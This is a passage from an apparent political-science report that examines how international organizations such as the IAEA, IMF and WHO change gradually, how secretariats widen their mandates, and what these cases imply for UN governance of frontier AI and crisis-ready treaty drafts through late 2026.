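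Each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and the state concerned, so rewriting them all would have required every state's consent. In 1993 the Agency's secretariat, under Hans Blix, began a review that it hoped to finish in two years. The secretariat concluded that the existing agreements allowed some improvements, such as taking environmental samples in places that inspectors could already enter. The Agency began to introduce these in 1995. Other measures needed new legal authority, and member states negotiated them in a committee.

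In May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, the Agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also report on matters such as uranium mining and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and must admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The Agency thus reinterpreted the agreements where the text left room and added a layer where it did not, which fits Mahoney and Thelen's table well.

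The protocol binds only states that accept it. The fifteen countries then in the European Union brought theirs into force in April 2004, and the United States followed in 2009. More than 140 states now have one in force, but Egypt has long refused. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol without ratifying it until 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021. Layering avoided the need for unanimity, but it let some of the states that most worried inspectors stay out.

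### Conversion: the IMF after fixed exchange rates

Governments founded the IMF in 1944 to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates. Each member declared a value for its currency, needed the Fund's agreement to change it substantially, and could borrow from the Fund to defend it. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped converting other governments' dollars into gold, a practice that had anchored the system. By March 1973 the main currencies were floating. The Fund had lost its central task but still had its staff, money and members.

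The purposes listed in the Fund's founding articles also included promoting monetary cooperation and lending to members short of foreign currency, neither of which depended on fixed rates. The Fund lent to countries hit by the oil price rise of 1973–74, and to Britain after the sterling crisis of 1976. Governments meanwhile brought the law into line with practice. France wanted to return to fixed rates and the United States did not, but they compromised in November 1975. The resulting amendment to the articles, which also raised the voting threshold to 85 percent, took effect in April 1978. It let members choose their own exchange-rate arrangements and required the Fund to monitor their policies.

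The Fund was created to manage exchange rates, but within about a decade of the move to floating rates it had acquired another role, managing debt crises. This began in August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments to foreign banks. The Fund's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, withheld its loan until the banks had promised new loans of their own. He had no legal authority over the banks, but they needed the Fund's programme to get their money back.

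This was only partly conversion, because governments also amended the articles and the Fund added new kinds of loan. The case also seems to contradict the table, since the United States could veto amendments. But the United States had abandoned the old system, and France did not have enough votes to save it alone. To fit this case, the table must count only the vetoes of those who want to keep the old function.

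The change gave the Fund more influence over countries that needed loans, because it could attach conditions to the loans. But the Fund lost authority over countries that did not borrow, since it could now only advise on exchange rates that had once required its consent. Governments have also converted national AI institutes by changing their priorities, which can likewise add one power and remove another.

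### Drift: the refugee definition

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Governments wrote it mainly for Europeans uprooted by the Second World War and its aftermath. A 1967 protocol removed the limits on date and place but kept the definition.

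In *Gradual change in international organisations*, Hanrieder (2014) treats what followed as a classic case of drift. She cites Alexander Betts, who argues that the refugee regime fails to protect new groups of people who flee for reasons other than individual persecution by their government. Someone escaping famine or state collapse, for example, may be in as much danger as a dissident but has a much weaker claim under the Convention.

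The refugee treaty drifted because the reasons people flee gradually changed while governments left its definition of a refugee alone for more than half a century. Some governments do not want to admit more people, and others fear that renegotiation would produce a narrower definition. African states added a regional layer to the global rule in 1969 by adopting a convention with a wider definition. The UN refugee agency also took on new groups, including people displaced within their own countries, as the UN General Assembly widened its mandate. The agency grew even though the treaty covered a smaller part of the problem. A treaty on AI could drift in a similar way if it applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation and developers learned to achieve the same capabilities with less.

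### Votes, money and the World Health Organization

Hanrieder also applies the idea of drift to organizations that lose influence while their mandates stay the same. In the late 1970s the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), in which each state has one vote, endorsed a list of essential medicines. The United States objected, withheld contributions and successfully pressed WHO to freeze its budget in real terms. Over time the United States and other donors moved more of their health projects to the World Bank and to new partnerships.

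This case leads her to predict that the type of change depends on who has votes and who has money. A coalition with both can reform an organization deliberately. If it has votes but no money, the richer states may go elsewhere and the organization drifts. If it has money but too few votes, it pays for a new layer. When no coalition of states is pressing for reform, the organization's own staff matter most. She presents the scheme as a starting point for research rather than a tested theory, but it suits UN agencies better than Mahoney and Thelen's table because the states that pay most there often cannot outvote the rest.

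WHO's work on population planning is an example of a new function supported by donations rather than by members' votes. The Vatican and Catholic member states opposed this work, so by the 1960s its supporters had turned to creating a special programme on human reproduction. Voluntary donations kept the programme fairly independent of WHO's ordinary decision-making.

The special programme on AIDS that WHO set up in 1987 shows how much a layer can strengthen an organization. Hanrieder (2014), in *Local orders in international organisations*, reports that annual donations rose from $30 million to $90 million by 1990, when the programme employed 400 people. By then it was WHO's largest programme, and the UN General Assembly had recognised WHO's leadership on AIDS. Donors also let the programme's managers decide how to spend the money.

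WHO then began to shrink the programme, although its mandate was unchanged, the epidemic was spreading and donors still supported it. Donations started to fall only in 1991, after the cuts had begun. Hanrieder attributes the cuts to a shift in the coalitions of officials and outside supporters that sustained WHO. Hiroshi Nakajima had become director-general in 1988, and the programme's founding head, Jonathan Mann, resigned in 1990. WHO moved experienced staff out and narrowed the work to medicine. A separate UN programme, UNAIDS, took over the lead in the mid-1990s, and by the end of the decade WHO had three full-time AIDS professionals.

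Layers can also make an organization harder to run as a whole. Hanrieder (2015), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, quotes Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became director-general of WHO in 1998, on how people described it at the time. Some said there were more than 50 WHOs, one for each programme at headquarters. Others counted seven (headquarters and the six regional offices), or two, one funded by the regular budget and the other by donations.

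WHO's regional offices owe their power to an older organization, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, founded in 1902. The Bureau's members made up 20 of the 51 delegations at WHO's founding conference in 1946. They stopped WHO from absorbing the Bureau immediately and settled for a promise to integrate it "in due course". The Bureau became WHO's office for the Americas but kept its independence. The other five regional offices were supposed to be subordinate to headquarters, but they copied the American office and chose their own directors.

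Later reforms gave the WHO's regional offices even more power. Halfdan Mahler, director-general from 1973 to 1988, wanted poorer countries to move resources from expensive hospitals to basic local care. He needed the regional offices to carry this out, so he let them allocate their own budgets and appoint most of their staff. They accepted the powers but did little to put his policy into practice. In 1987 he publicly regretted the result, and a proposal from the American and Guyanese members of the executive board to restore central control failed. Brundtland later tried again to restore it, reassigning 750 of about 1,200 headquarters staff and asking the regions to plan their budgets jointly with Geneva, but the regions hardly cooperated.

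In *International organization in time* (2015), Hanrieder calls this pattern a fragmentation trap, in which fragmentation both results from failed reform and makes the next reform more likely to fail. She acknowledges that WHO is an extreme case but finds a similar process in UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. Donor-funded layers are common elsewhere too. The World Bank has more than 1,000 trust funds with only loose ties to its core structures. Sridhar and Woods (2013) compare such funding to the Trojan horse, because wealthy governments may use it to pursue their own aims inside an international organization.

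A few rich states could use the same method to fund an AI testing unit inside an existing UN agency. They might get it much sooner than a new treaty, and it could do good work. But a change in the agency's leadership could still threaten the unit, as happened to WHO's AIDS programme despite its money, staff and wide recognition.

### How gradual change differs from spillover

Spillover and the gradual modes both explain change between upheavals. Spillover traces it to a problem in a shared task. Mahoney and Thelen start instead with people who dislike the present arrangement, or who see a use for it that its founders did not intend, and ask which kind of change the existing rules let them pursue.

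The same event can therefore fit both accounts. The IAEA's inspections had failed at their existing task, and governments responded by strengthening the agency's authority within the same field. Schmitter would call this build-up, while "layering" describes the legal form governments chose. In Mahoney and Thelen's account, preferences can also change through experience, much as Haas expected. German trade unions opposed company-based training in the late nineteenth century, but came to defend it once many of their members had qualified through it.

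The two accounts differ more on direction. Haas expected integration to shift authority towards the centre, whereas gradual change has no built-in tendency to do so. At WHO, authority moved to the regional offices and leadership on AIDS moved to a separate programme, an outcome close to what Schmitter called spill-around. The shrinking of WHO's AIDS programme is also hard for neofunctionalists to explain, because they expect international officials to seek larger mandates.

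The evidence that gradual routes work well in quiet times is weaker than the word "gradual" suggests. The Additional Protocol followed a war, the IMF's new role followed a monetary collapse and a debt crisis, and WHO's AIDS programme followed the outbreak of the epidemic. Gradual routes have given international bodies new tasks, more money and inspections of states that agree to them. Without a shock, they have rarely given a body authority over a powerful state that objects, or removed a veto that a state wants to keep.

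The main exceptions come from the European Community, where the Court of Justice established the priority of European law and the Single European Act limited the national veto. Both built on founding treaties that already provided for binding decisions. Governments can also increase an organization's authority in a quiet period by negotiating a replacement. In trade talks from 1986 to 1994, they created the World Trade Organization and made its rulings on disputes binding unless every member, including the winner, rejected them. They insisted that members accept the whole package, which Hanrieder sees as a deliberate way to prevent layering. But this authority depended on members continuing to appoint appeal judges. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear cases. Since then, a losing state has been able to stall a ruling by appealing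 it.

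## How secretariats widen their own mandates

Governments have several ways to control the people who work for an international organization, including blocking appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. But those people also have ways to expand their own work, and the permanent staff, called the secretariat, often want a larger role than the organization's members intended.

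Political scientists treat the member states as principals, who delegate a task, and the secretariat as their agent, which carries it out. They call it agency slack when the agent departs from the principals' wishes.

### Why states delegate and how they keep control

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), a volume edited by Darren Hawkins and three colleagues, sets out the usual reasons governments delegate. They want a neutral party to settle disputes and expertise that would be wasteful for each to build alone. They also delegate to make their promises credible, since a state that lets outsiders inspect its laboratories is harder to suspect of cheating.

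Delegation gives a secretariat's staff information that governments lack. Inspectors of AI models would know which tests a model had failed and how its developer had responded. Officials who draft agreements also learn what each government would accept, and can use this to decide which options to propose.

States can limit this expansion by writing a narrow mandate, demanding regular reports, approving the budget a year or two at a time, choosing the head of the organization and overruling particular decisions. In a 1984 article on the US Congress, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which a principal routinely checks on its agent, from "fire alarms", in which it relies on affected people to complain. Fire alarms take less work for the principal, but in AI they would favour the states that host the leading developers. A company that thought inspectors had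 exceeded their powers would tell its own government first, and other states might never hear of it.

All these controls have drawbacks. Inspectors who need permission for each visit cannot reassure anyone, so states that want credible inspections have to accept some risk of slack.

### How voting rules create slack

Mark Pollack, in his work on the European Community in the 1990s, stressed that an agent's freedom depends heavily on how many principals must agree to overrule it. To see why, suppose a body's authority can range from 0, where it only hosts meetings, to 10, where it can order a developer to withdraw a model. Three states prefer 2, 5 and 8, and the secretariat prefers 9. Each wants the result to be as close as possible to its own preference. The secretariat first interprets its mandate, and the states can then replace that interpretation.

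If the states must agree unanimously to overrule the secretariat, it can keep policy at 8, because the state that prefers 8 will refuse any change. It cannot keep policy at 9, because all three states prefer 8 to 9.

If a majority is enough to overrule the secretariat, the secretariat can hold only 5. The states at 2 and 5 will vote together to bring anything higher back down to 5, but the state at 5 has no reason to agree to go lower.

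Overruling the secretariat also takes time, staff and goodwill. Suppose this effort is worth one point on the scale to each state, so a state acts only if it would gain more than one point. Under majority rule, the secretariat can now reach 6, because the state at 5 would gain only one point by bringing the body back to 5. At 6.1, that state would gain 1.1 points and would act together with the state at 2. Under unanimity, the secretariat can now have the 9 it wanted, because the state at 8 would gain only one point by pulling the body back to 8.

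The results change again if the secretariat needs approval before it acts. Suppose the body's authority is now 2 and the secretariat makes a proposal that the states cannot amend. Under unanimity, the state at 2 blocks any change. Under majority rule, the secretariat can get almost 8. The state at 5 is three points from the current level, so it accepts any increase that stops short of 8, and the state at 8 also agrees.

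| What the states must do | Votes needed | Most the secretariat can get |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule it, at no cost | All three | 8 |
| Overrule it, at a cost of 1 each | All three | 9 |
| Overrule it, at no cost | Two | 5 |
| Overrule it, at a cost of 1 each | Two | 6 |
| Approve its proposal first, starting from 2 | All three | 2 |
| Approve its proposal first, starting from 2 | Two | Just under 8 |

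A unanimity rule therefore protects a secretariat that can act on its own, but stops one that needs its members' permission from acting. The outcome also depends on how much authority the body already has. If its authority were already 4, the state at 5 would be fairly content and would reject any proposal of 6 or higher. Officials who propose a change gain most when their members find the present arrangement intolerable.

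The example helps to explain why the European Court of Justice extended its powers further than the European Commission did. Governments can undo the Court's reading of a treaty only by amending the treaty, and all of them must ratify the amendment, but they can stop a Commission proposal by not approving it. The Commission is stronger where the Council can adopt a proposal by qualified majority, because the Council normally needs unanimity to amend it.

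The model gives every state equal weight, but a large donor can punish a secretariat without winning any vote. It also assumes that states know what the staff are doing. If states have to investigate first, overruling the staff becomes harder, which gives the staff more slack. The threat of being overruled may also be enough to keep officials in line, so years without open conflict can mean either that the staff are obedient or that nobody is watching them.

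### Staff as designers and as experts

For *Organizational Progeny* (2014) and an earlier article, Tana Johnson studied a sample of nearly 200 intergovernmental organizations to see whether staff of existing organizations had helped to design them. In most cases they had. She also recorded the means of control that states kept, such as vetoes, oversight and power over funding. Organizations that international staff had helped to design were better insulated from state control than those that governments had designed alone.

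This goes beyond slack in an existing body, because the staff influence the rules that later determine how much slack there is. In a related paper, Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen argue that governments may knowingly give officials a say in the design to persuade them to contribute expertise the governments need. The correlation may partly reflect the kind of organization involved, since governments that already want an independent technical body are also more likely to invite experts to plan it. Johnson's measure also concerns formal rules, and a body with few formal vetoes may still do as its main donor asks.

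Governments took back some control over climate assessment through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the mid-1980s, a small scientific advisory group set up by two UN bodies and an international science council was assessing climate change with little supervision. The United States wanted governments to have more say. In 1988 the two UN bodies created the panel, and government delegates approve its summaries line by line.

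Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore think the principal–agent model misses a large part of officials' power. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they argue that people defer to international staff because the staff are seen as impartial experts who follow rules. The staff can then influence what governments want by defining the problem. In the 1950s, economists at the International Monetary Fund developed a model in which a country's payments deficit came largely from excess credit at home. Once governments accepted this diagnosis, it seemed reasonable for the Fund's loans to carry conditions on domestic budgets and banking.

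In terms of the example, expertise changes the states' own positions. If a scientific assessment persuades the state at 5 to prefer 7, a majority will vote for 7 and no slack will be visible. An official definition of "loss of control" over an AI system could have that effect, because it would influence which powers look necessary.

Barnett and Finnemore don't claim that expert staff always seek more to do. In one of their cases, the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the UN Secretariat's peacekeeping staff had learned to stay neutral and act only with the consent of the parties. They interpreted the killing as part of a civil war, so they did not press the Security Council to intervene.

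### When officials are decisive

The main evidence against this account is Moravcsik's finding that the Commission was rarely decisive in the large European bargains. In *A New Statecraft?* (1999), he explains that many other scholars concluded the opposite because they recorded that officials had made proposals and that governments later signed something similar, but did not ask whether a government could have made the same proposals just as easily. A government usually could have, and often did. He allows an exception where governments have failed to organise support at home. Officials in contact with companies and ministries in several countries may then be able to build a coalition that no single government could, as the Commission did for the single market.

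Much of the disagreement comes from studying different decisions. Moravcsik looks at treaty negotiations, which ministers follow closely. Scholars of delegation tend to look at what happens afterwards, when officials interpret the rules week by week and few ministers pay attention. Officials should have the most influence when governments disagree with one another, when undoing a decision takes many votes, when officials know things that governments don't, and when their funding comes from more than one source. They should have the least when a powerful state cares about the outcome and has its own experts. On frontier AI, the United States and China both care about the outcome and have their own experts, so officials should have little influence over them. Many of the conditions that favour officials hold for almost every other country.

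### The UN Secretariat and AI, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, TRT World quoted António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as favourable to an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea OpenAI had floated the month before. He added that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

Guterres could appoint advisers without a vote, and later that year he set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund, among other things. The body did not recommend an agency at that stage, though it thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. That month all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to a panel and a dialogue. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Взяти під контроль розвиток ШІ поки є час закликав генсек ООН*, Guterres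 has dated the UN's mandate on AI from that compact and the wider Pact for the Future, and noted that he first raised the subject in the General Assembly in 2017.

The Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 panel members Guterres had recommended. The United States voted against but had no veto. The panel's members serve as individuals, and governments don't approve its reports line by line as they do for the climate panel. This makes the panel similar to the insulated bodies in Johnson's data, but its mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

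| Step | Who could decide | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Guterres | Completed its report in 2024 |
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly | Both at work, with no power over states or developers |
| Global Fund for AI | General Assembly | Proposed |
| Bridgetown summit | Guterres and the host government | Held on 23 November |
| Risk management framework | Member states | Guterres has asked for talks |
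| Agency on the model of the IAEA | Member states, by treaty | No negotiations |

Guterres made the most progress where he could act alone or needed only a General Assembly majority. The UN works on many more AI issues than it did in 2023, but it still has no authority over frontier AI developers.

It is hard to say how much of even this was Guterres's doing. The Associated Press, in Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, wrote that the Assembly founded the panel at his "behest". But others had the same idea. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, recall that their advocacy group proposed an international panel to the advisory body, and believe that this informed the body's recommendations. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission whom Stokel-Walker interviewed,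 also helped to secure both new bodies. Moravcsik would conclude from this that states could have managed without the Secretariat. The sequence suggests that Guterres had a more limited kind of influence, in that his advisers turned a widely shared idea into a specific proposal just before governments had a compact to negotiate. The result was a panel inside the UN whose members he would nominate. There is little sign that he persuaded any government to accept more authority than it wanted.

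Guterres has also broadened support for a UN role on AI. The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. By his count, 111 of these had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026) reports that he called at the opening for common methods of verifying risks, and promised to ask the Assembly for a fund to build skills and affordable computing power everywhere. This combination of safety measures and money for poorer countries resembles the packages that Haas associated with cultivated spillover. Poorer countries hold most of the votes in the Assembly, though almost no frontier developers are based there.

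### The Bridgetown summit

In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower AI development, reporters asked Guterres whether the coming meeting of world leaders should also serve as an AI summit. He said there was no time to prepare one, but that a serious summit would make sense at the right moment. Days later he told the General Assembly that states should work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reports.

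The summit took place two months later, on 23 November, in Bridgetown, with Barbados as co-host. Guterres repeated his call for a framework there. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, along with help for countries that could not carry these out alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop it within a year. The UN News Service's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) quotes a sentence from his call in which he sets no deadline and asks states only to begin talking.

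His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had presented the framework modestly. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he says that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. This makes the framework easier to accept for governments that fear a growing UN role. But agreement on it would not by itself create a body able to verify anything. Independent oversight could become the first step towards such a body, but only if governments later gave the overseers access to models and developers.

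The meeting was fairly small, with about 150 participants expected, including a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. The organisers planned no negotiated text. Gill said the meeting built on existing momentum, including a call by Norway and Finland, signed by 32 states, for control of frontier models. Governments were therefore already acting on the issue when Guterres convened them. According to Xinhua's summary, the final Call to Action urged more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, which suited most member states better than it suited advocates of binding safety rules.

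### The missing successor

In the example, the states could have avoided slack by hiring a secretariat that preferred 5. UN members can try to do the same when they choose the Secretary-General, though some have more say than others. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, which requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. As permanent members, the United States and China, which host most of the leading AI developers, can each reject any candidate.

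Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 and had no successor by early December. After the tenth informal poll on 30 November, every candidate still faced opposition from at least one permanent member, according to The National's *UN Secretary-General race* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour and four against, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, only one of them from a permanent member.

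None of the leading candidates has made an AI agency central to a campaign. Grynspan has treated AI mainly as a development issue. As head of UN Trade and Development, she presented a report in 2025 warning that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were absent from the main discussions on governing AI, and proposing shared computing facilities. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who runs the IAEA, is sceptical about copying it. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reports that he argued at a debate in July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult, and that he proposed a collaborative platform for agreeing rules of behaviour. Three permanent members opposed him in the tenth poll.

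Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorean-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, went furthest of the candidates on AI. In September she called for regulating it like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted against her in November. The ballots are secret and depend on many other matters, so they don't measure opinion on AI. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has said that Washington wants someone who can resolve conflicts, and has asked what the UN's growing budget has achieved.

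If the deadlock lasts, the post could fall vacant. According to Politis' *Στενεύουν τα χρονικά περιθώρια για την εκλογή νέου γενικού γραμματέα του ΟΗΕ*, the Charter does not automatically extend the Secretary-General's term, and the deputy's term cannot outlast it. The one precedent is from 1950, when the Council told the Assembly that it could not agree, and the Assembly extended Trygve Lie's term by three years on its own authority. Diplomats told the Associated Press that an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

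Guterres's departure will show which of his initiatives depend on him. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are based on a General Assembly resolution, and members can review their mandates in 2027 or 2028. The fund and the risk framework are not yet based on one. A caretaker Secretary-General would have little authority to press for either, and the year Guterres reportedly gave governments for the framework ends in November 2027.

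## Plans drafted before a crisis and what happens to them

Governments have not yet negotiated a text for the risk framework that Guterres wants. If a serious AI accident happened tomorrow, they would have to write an agreement from scratch or use a blueprint, an institutional plan drafted before a political majority supported it.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly adopt plans they have ignored for years. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that specialists tended to have a favourite proposal already and wait for a problem that would justify it, rather than start with a problem and look for a solution. Supporters of urban public transport, for instance, promoted it first as a way to reduce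 congestion, then pollution, and later energy use.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run largely separately. In the problem stream, accidents, statistics and complaints draw attention to something that officials think government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and combine proposals, and drop those that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes leaders receptive. Somebody then has to connect the problem to a proposal before leaders lose interest, which may happen within months and usually happens sooner than specialists can write a workable plan from nothing.

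An open policy window resembles the permissive conditions of a critical juncture, but Kingdon's model also covers minor laws. The model's main weakness is its claim that the streams are separate, since people often define a problem to suit the solution they are promoting.

Kingdon also studied only one national government, whereas a treaty needs favourable politics in several countries at once. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders in each of two countries are open to an AI treaty 20 percent of the time. If their openness varies independently, both are open only 4 percent of the time. A shock that hits both countries can make their leaders receptive at the same time, so shocks should matter more for treaties than for national laws.

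### What a ready plan contributes

A plan written in advance saves drafting time but does not shorten ratification. It can also become a focal point, an option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Similarly, governments that each want a slightly different organization may accept the one existing draft, provided they all prefer it to having none.

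Whoever drafts the text gains an advantage, because others have to use up time and goodwill on every change they want. A secretariat that makes the opening proposal benefits in much the same way.

### Five cases

| Case | Text that existed | Who held it | From shock to agreement | What governments lost or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuman Plan, 1950–51 | Schuman's declaration, then a working draft of the treaty | French government | 11 months from the speech (no single shock) | British membership, and some of the High Authority's independence |
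| International Energy Agency, 1973–74 | Rules for sharing oil among European states | OECD, a club of industrial countries | 13 months | French membership |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Two sets of non-binding guidelines | IAEA | 5 months | Binding safety standards, and a duty to report weapons accidents |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Detailed plan for an international atomic authority | US government | No agreement | The whole scheme |
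| Pandemic Agreement, 2020–25 | General health regulations, but no draft of a new treaty | WHO | 64 months | Detailed terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines |

Monnet drafted the Schuman Plan in time for a London meeting where the American, British and French foreign ministers would discuss Germany. France expected pressure there to let German steel production grow. When talks on the plan opened in June 1950, Monnet's team supplied the working draft. France had asked governments to accept the principle of a binding authority before they joined. Britain refused and stayed out of the Community until 1973. The six governments that joined had already accepted the principle, so they argued over the High Authority's powers rather than whether to have one.

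The International Energy Agency had much less to build on. When Arab producers restricted oil exports in October 1973, the OECD already had a scheme for sharing oil in Europe, but starting it required a unanimous decision, which members never reached. The United States called a conference for February 1974, and sixteen states signed an agreement creating the agency that November. They housed it within the OECD and applied the agreement provisionally while parliaments ratified it. They also dropped the unanimity requirement, so that sharing would begin once supplies had fallen by 7 percent unless a large weighted majority voted to stop it.

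The next oil crisis did not activate the sharing scheme. In 1979 the Iranian revolution helped to more than double the price of oil, but the members' overall shortfall stayed below the 7 percent trigger. The founders had chosen a measure that was easy to check but missed most of the damage.

A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, cites the energy agency as proof that governments can move quickly when they start from what a new body needs to do. The case supports her argument because the founders had a clear function for the agency and very little existing text they could use.

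After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public statement for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. In the summer of 1986, experts used these guidelines to draft two conventions in under four weeks, and states adopted both in September. The notification convention took effect a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states. The conventions also required little of states, which had to warn others about accidents that might affect them and cooperate on assistance, but did not have to change their reactors. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994.

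The American plan of 1946 was far more ambitious. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee published that March, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a state seized a plant, others would have time to respond before it could build a bomb. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June and added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy them first, and to keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

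The Baruch Plan was detailed and came from the only country that then had nuclear weapons, but it gave the Soviet Union very little reason to agree. Some historians blame Baruch's changes to the original proposal for the failure, but the original might have failed too, since the Soviet Union was already working urgently on its own bomb. Maas (2024), in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, says that the plan's failure led to decades of delay in governing nuclear weapons effectively. This probably overstates the plan's importance, because the rivalry that defeated it would have delayed other schemes too.

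Negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement started without a draft. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, and its members agreed to negotiate in December 2021, received a first full draft in February 2023 and adopted the agreement in May 2025. A ready text could have saved much of the first three years, but governments went on arguing for 27 months after they had one. Poorer states wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for supplying samples of new pathogens. The negotiators left the details to an annex, and states cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members have adopted that annex. The same governments amended the existing health regulations in June 2024, almost a year before they adopted the new treaty.

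In these five cases, the quality of the draft mattered less than whether the states that had to agree wanted roughly the same thing. Two of the successful organizations went ahead without a major country that objected, and the Chernobyl conventions required too little to provoke much resistance. Baruch's plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and a body for frontier AI similarly depends on the United States and China.

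### Chatham House's case for preparation

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend preparing now for an AI crisis. Their paper for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules nearly impossible at present. A crisis could change that, but the resulting rules may be poor if nobody has prepared. They call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before one happens.

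The paper compares three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and WHO had no means of enforcement.

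Chatham House concludes that governments respond better to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It also expects a better response to shocks that hurt all the major powers equally than to those that let one power blame another.

One of its main proposals is the "off-the-shelf" treaty. States would agree in advance on the treaty's scope and main obligations, divide the text into modules that they could match to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. They could leave the hardest questions about enforcement, costs and sovereignty until the treaty was about to take effect. That would make drafting easier, but the Baruch Plan failed on such questions, and the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement postponed another. A treaty that leaves them open may save time only on the parts that governments would have settled quickly anyway.

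Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States and its neighbours had been proposing a text since about 2010. No sudden disaster led governments to adopt it. An important step came in 2013, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on these gases. Kigali therefore shows that a draft can be useful once the leading powers have made a bargain, but not that a crisis will produce such a bargain.

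The paper also recommends trigger conditions. National governments would give themselves emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting its operations, that start automatically in defined circumstances. Courts and the public would have to be able to scrutinise how governments use these powers. Internationally, crossing an agreed "red line" would start procedures such as reporting a threat. The energy agency's experience suggests that choosing the trigger would be difficult. Governments could at least measure a 7 percent fall in oil supplies, whereas deciding whether developers have lost control of an AI system takes judgement, and the company involved would hold most of the evidence.

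### Testing the argument for selection

The paper includes COVID-19, which is a failure, and WannaCry, which is at best a success within Britain, so it does not select only successes. But three cases are too few to support its explanation. It attributes the response to the financial crisis to four conditions: equal harm, existing institutions, clear causes and concentrated authority. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and three cases cannot show which conditions matter. It is also easy to judge an institution weak after it has failed. The WHO was more than 70 years old in 2020 and had binding regulations, so an observer in 2019 could reasonably have counted it as preparation for a pandemic.

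A better test compares texts that were ready when the same crisis began. On 11 September 2001, only four states had joined a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. Within three weeks, the UN Security Council had made several of its main provisions binding on every state. Negotiators also had a draft of a comprehensive convention against terrorism, which India had proposed in 1996. They could not agree on how it should treat armed forces and national liberation movements, and governments have never adopted it.

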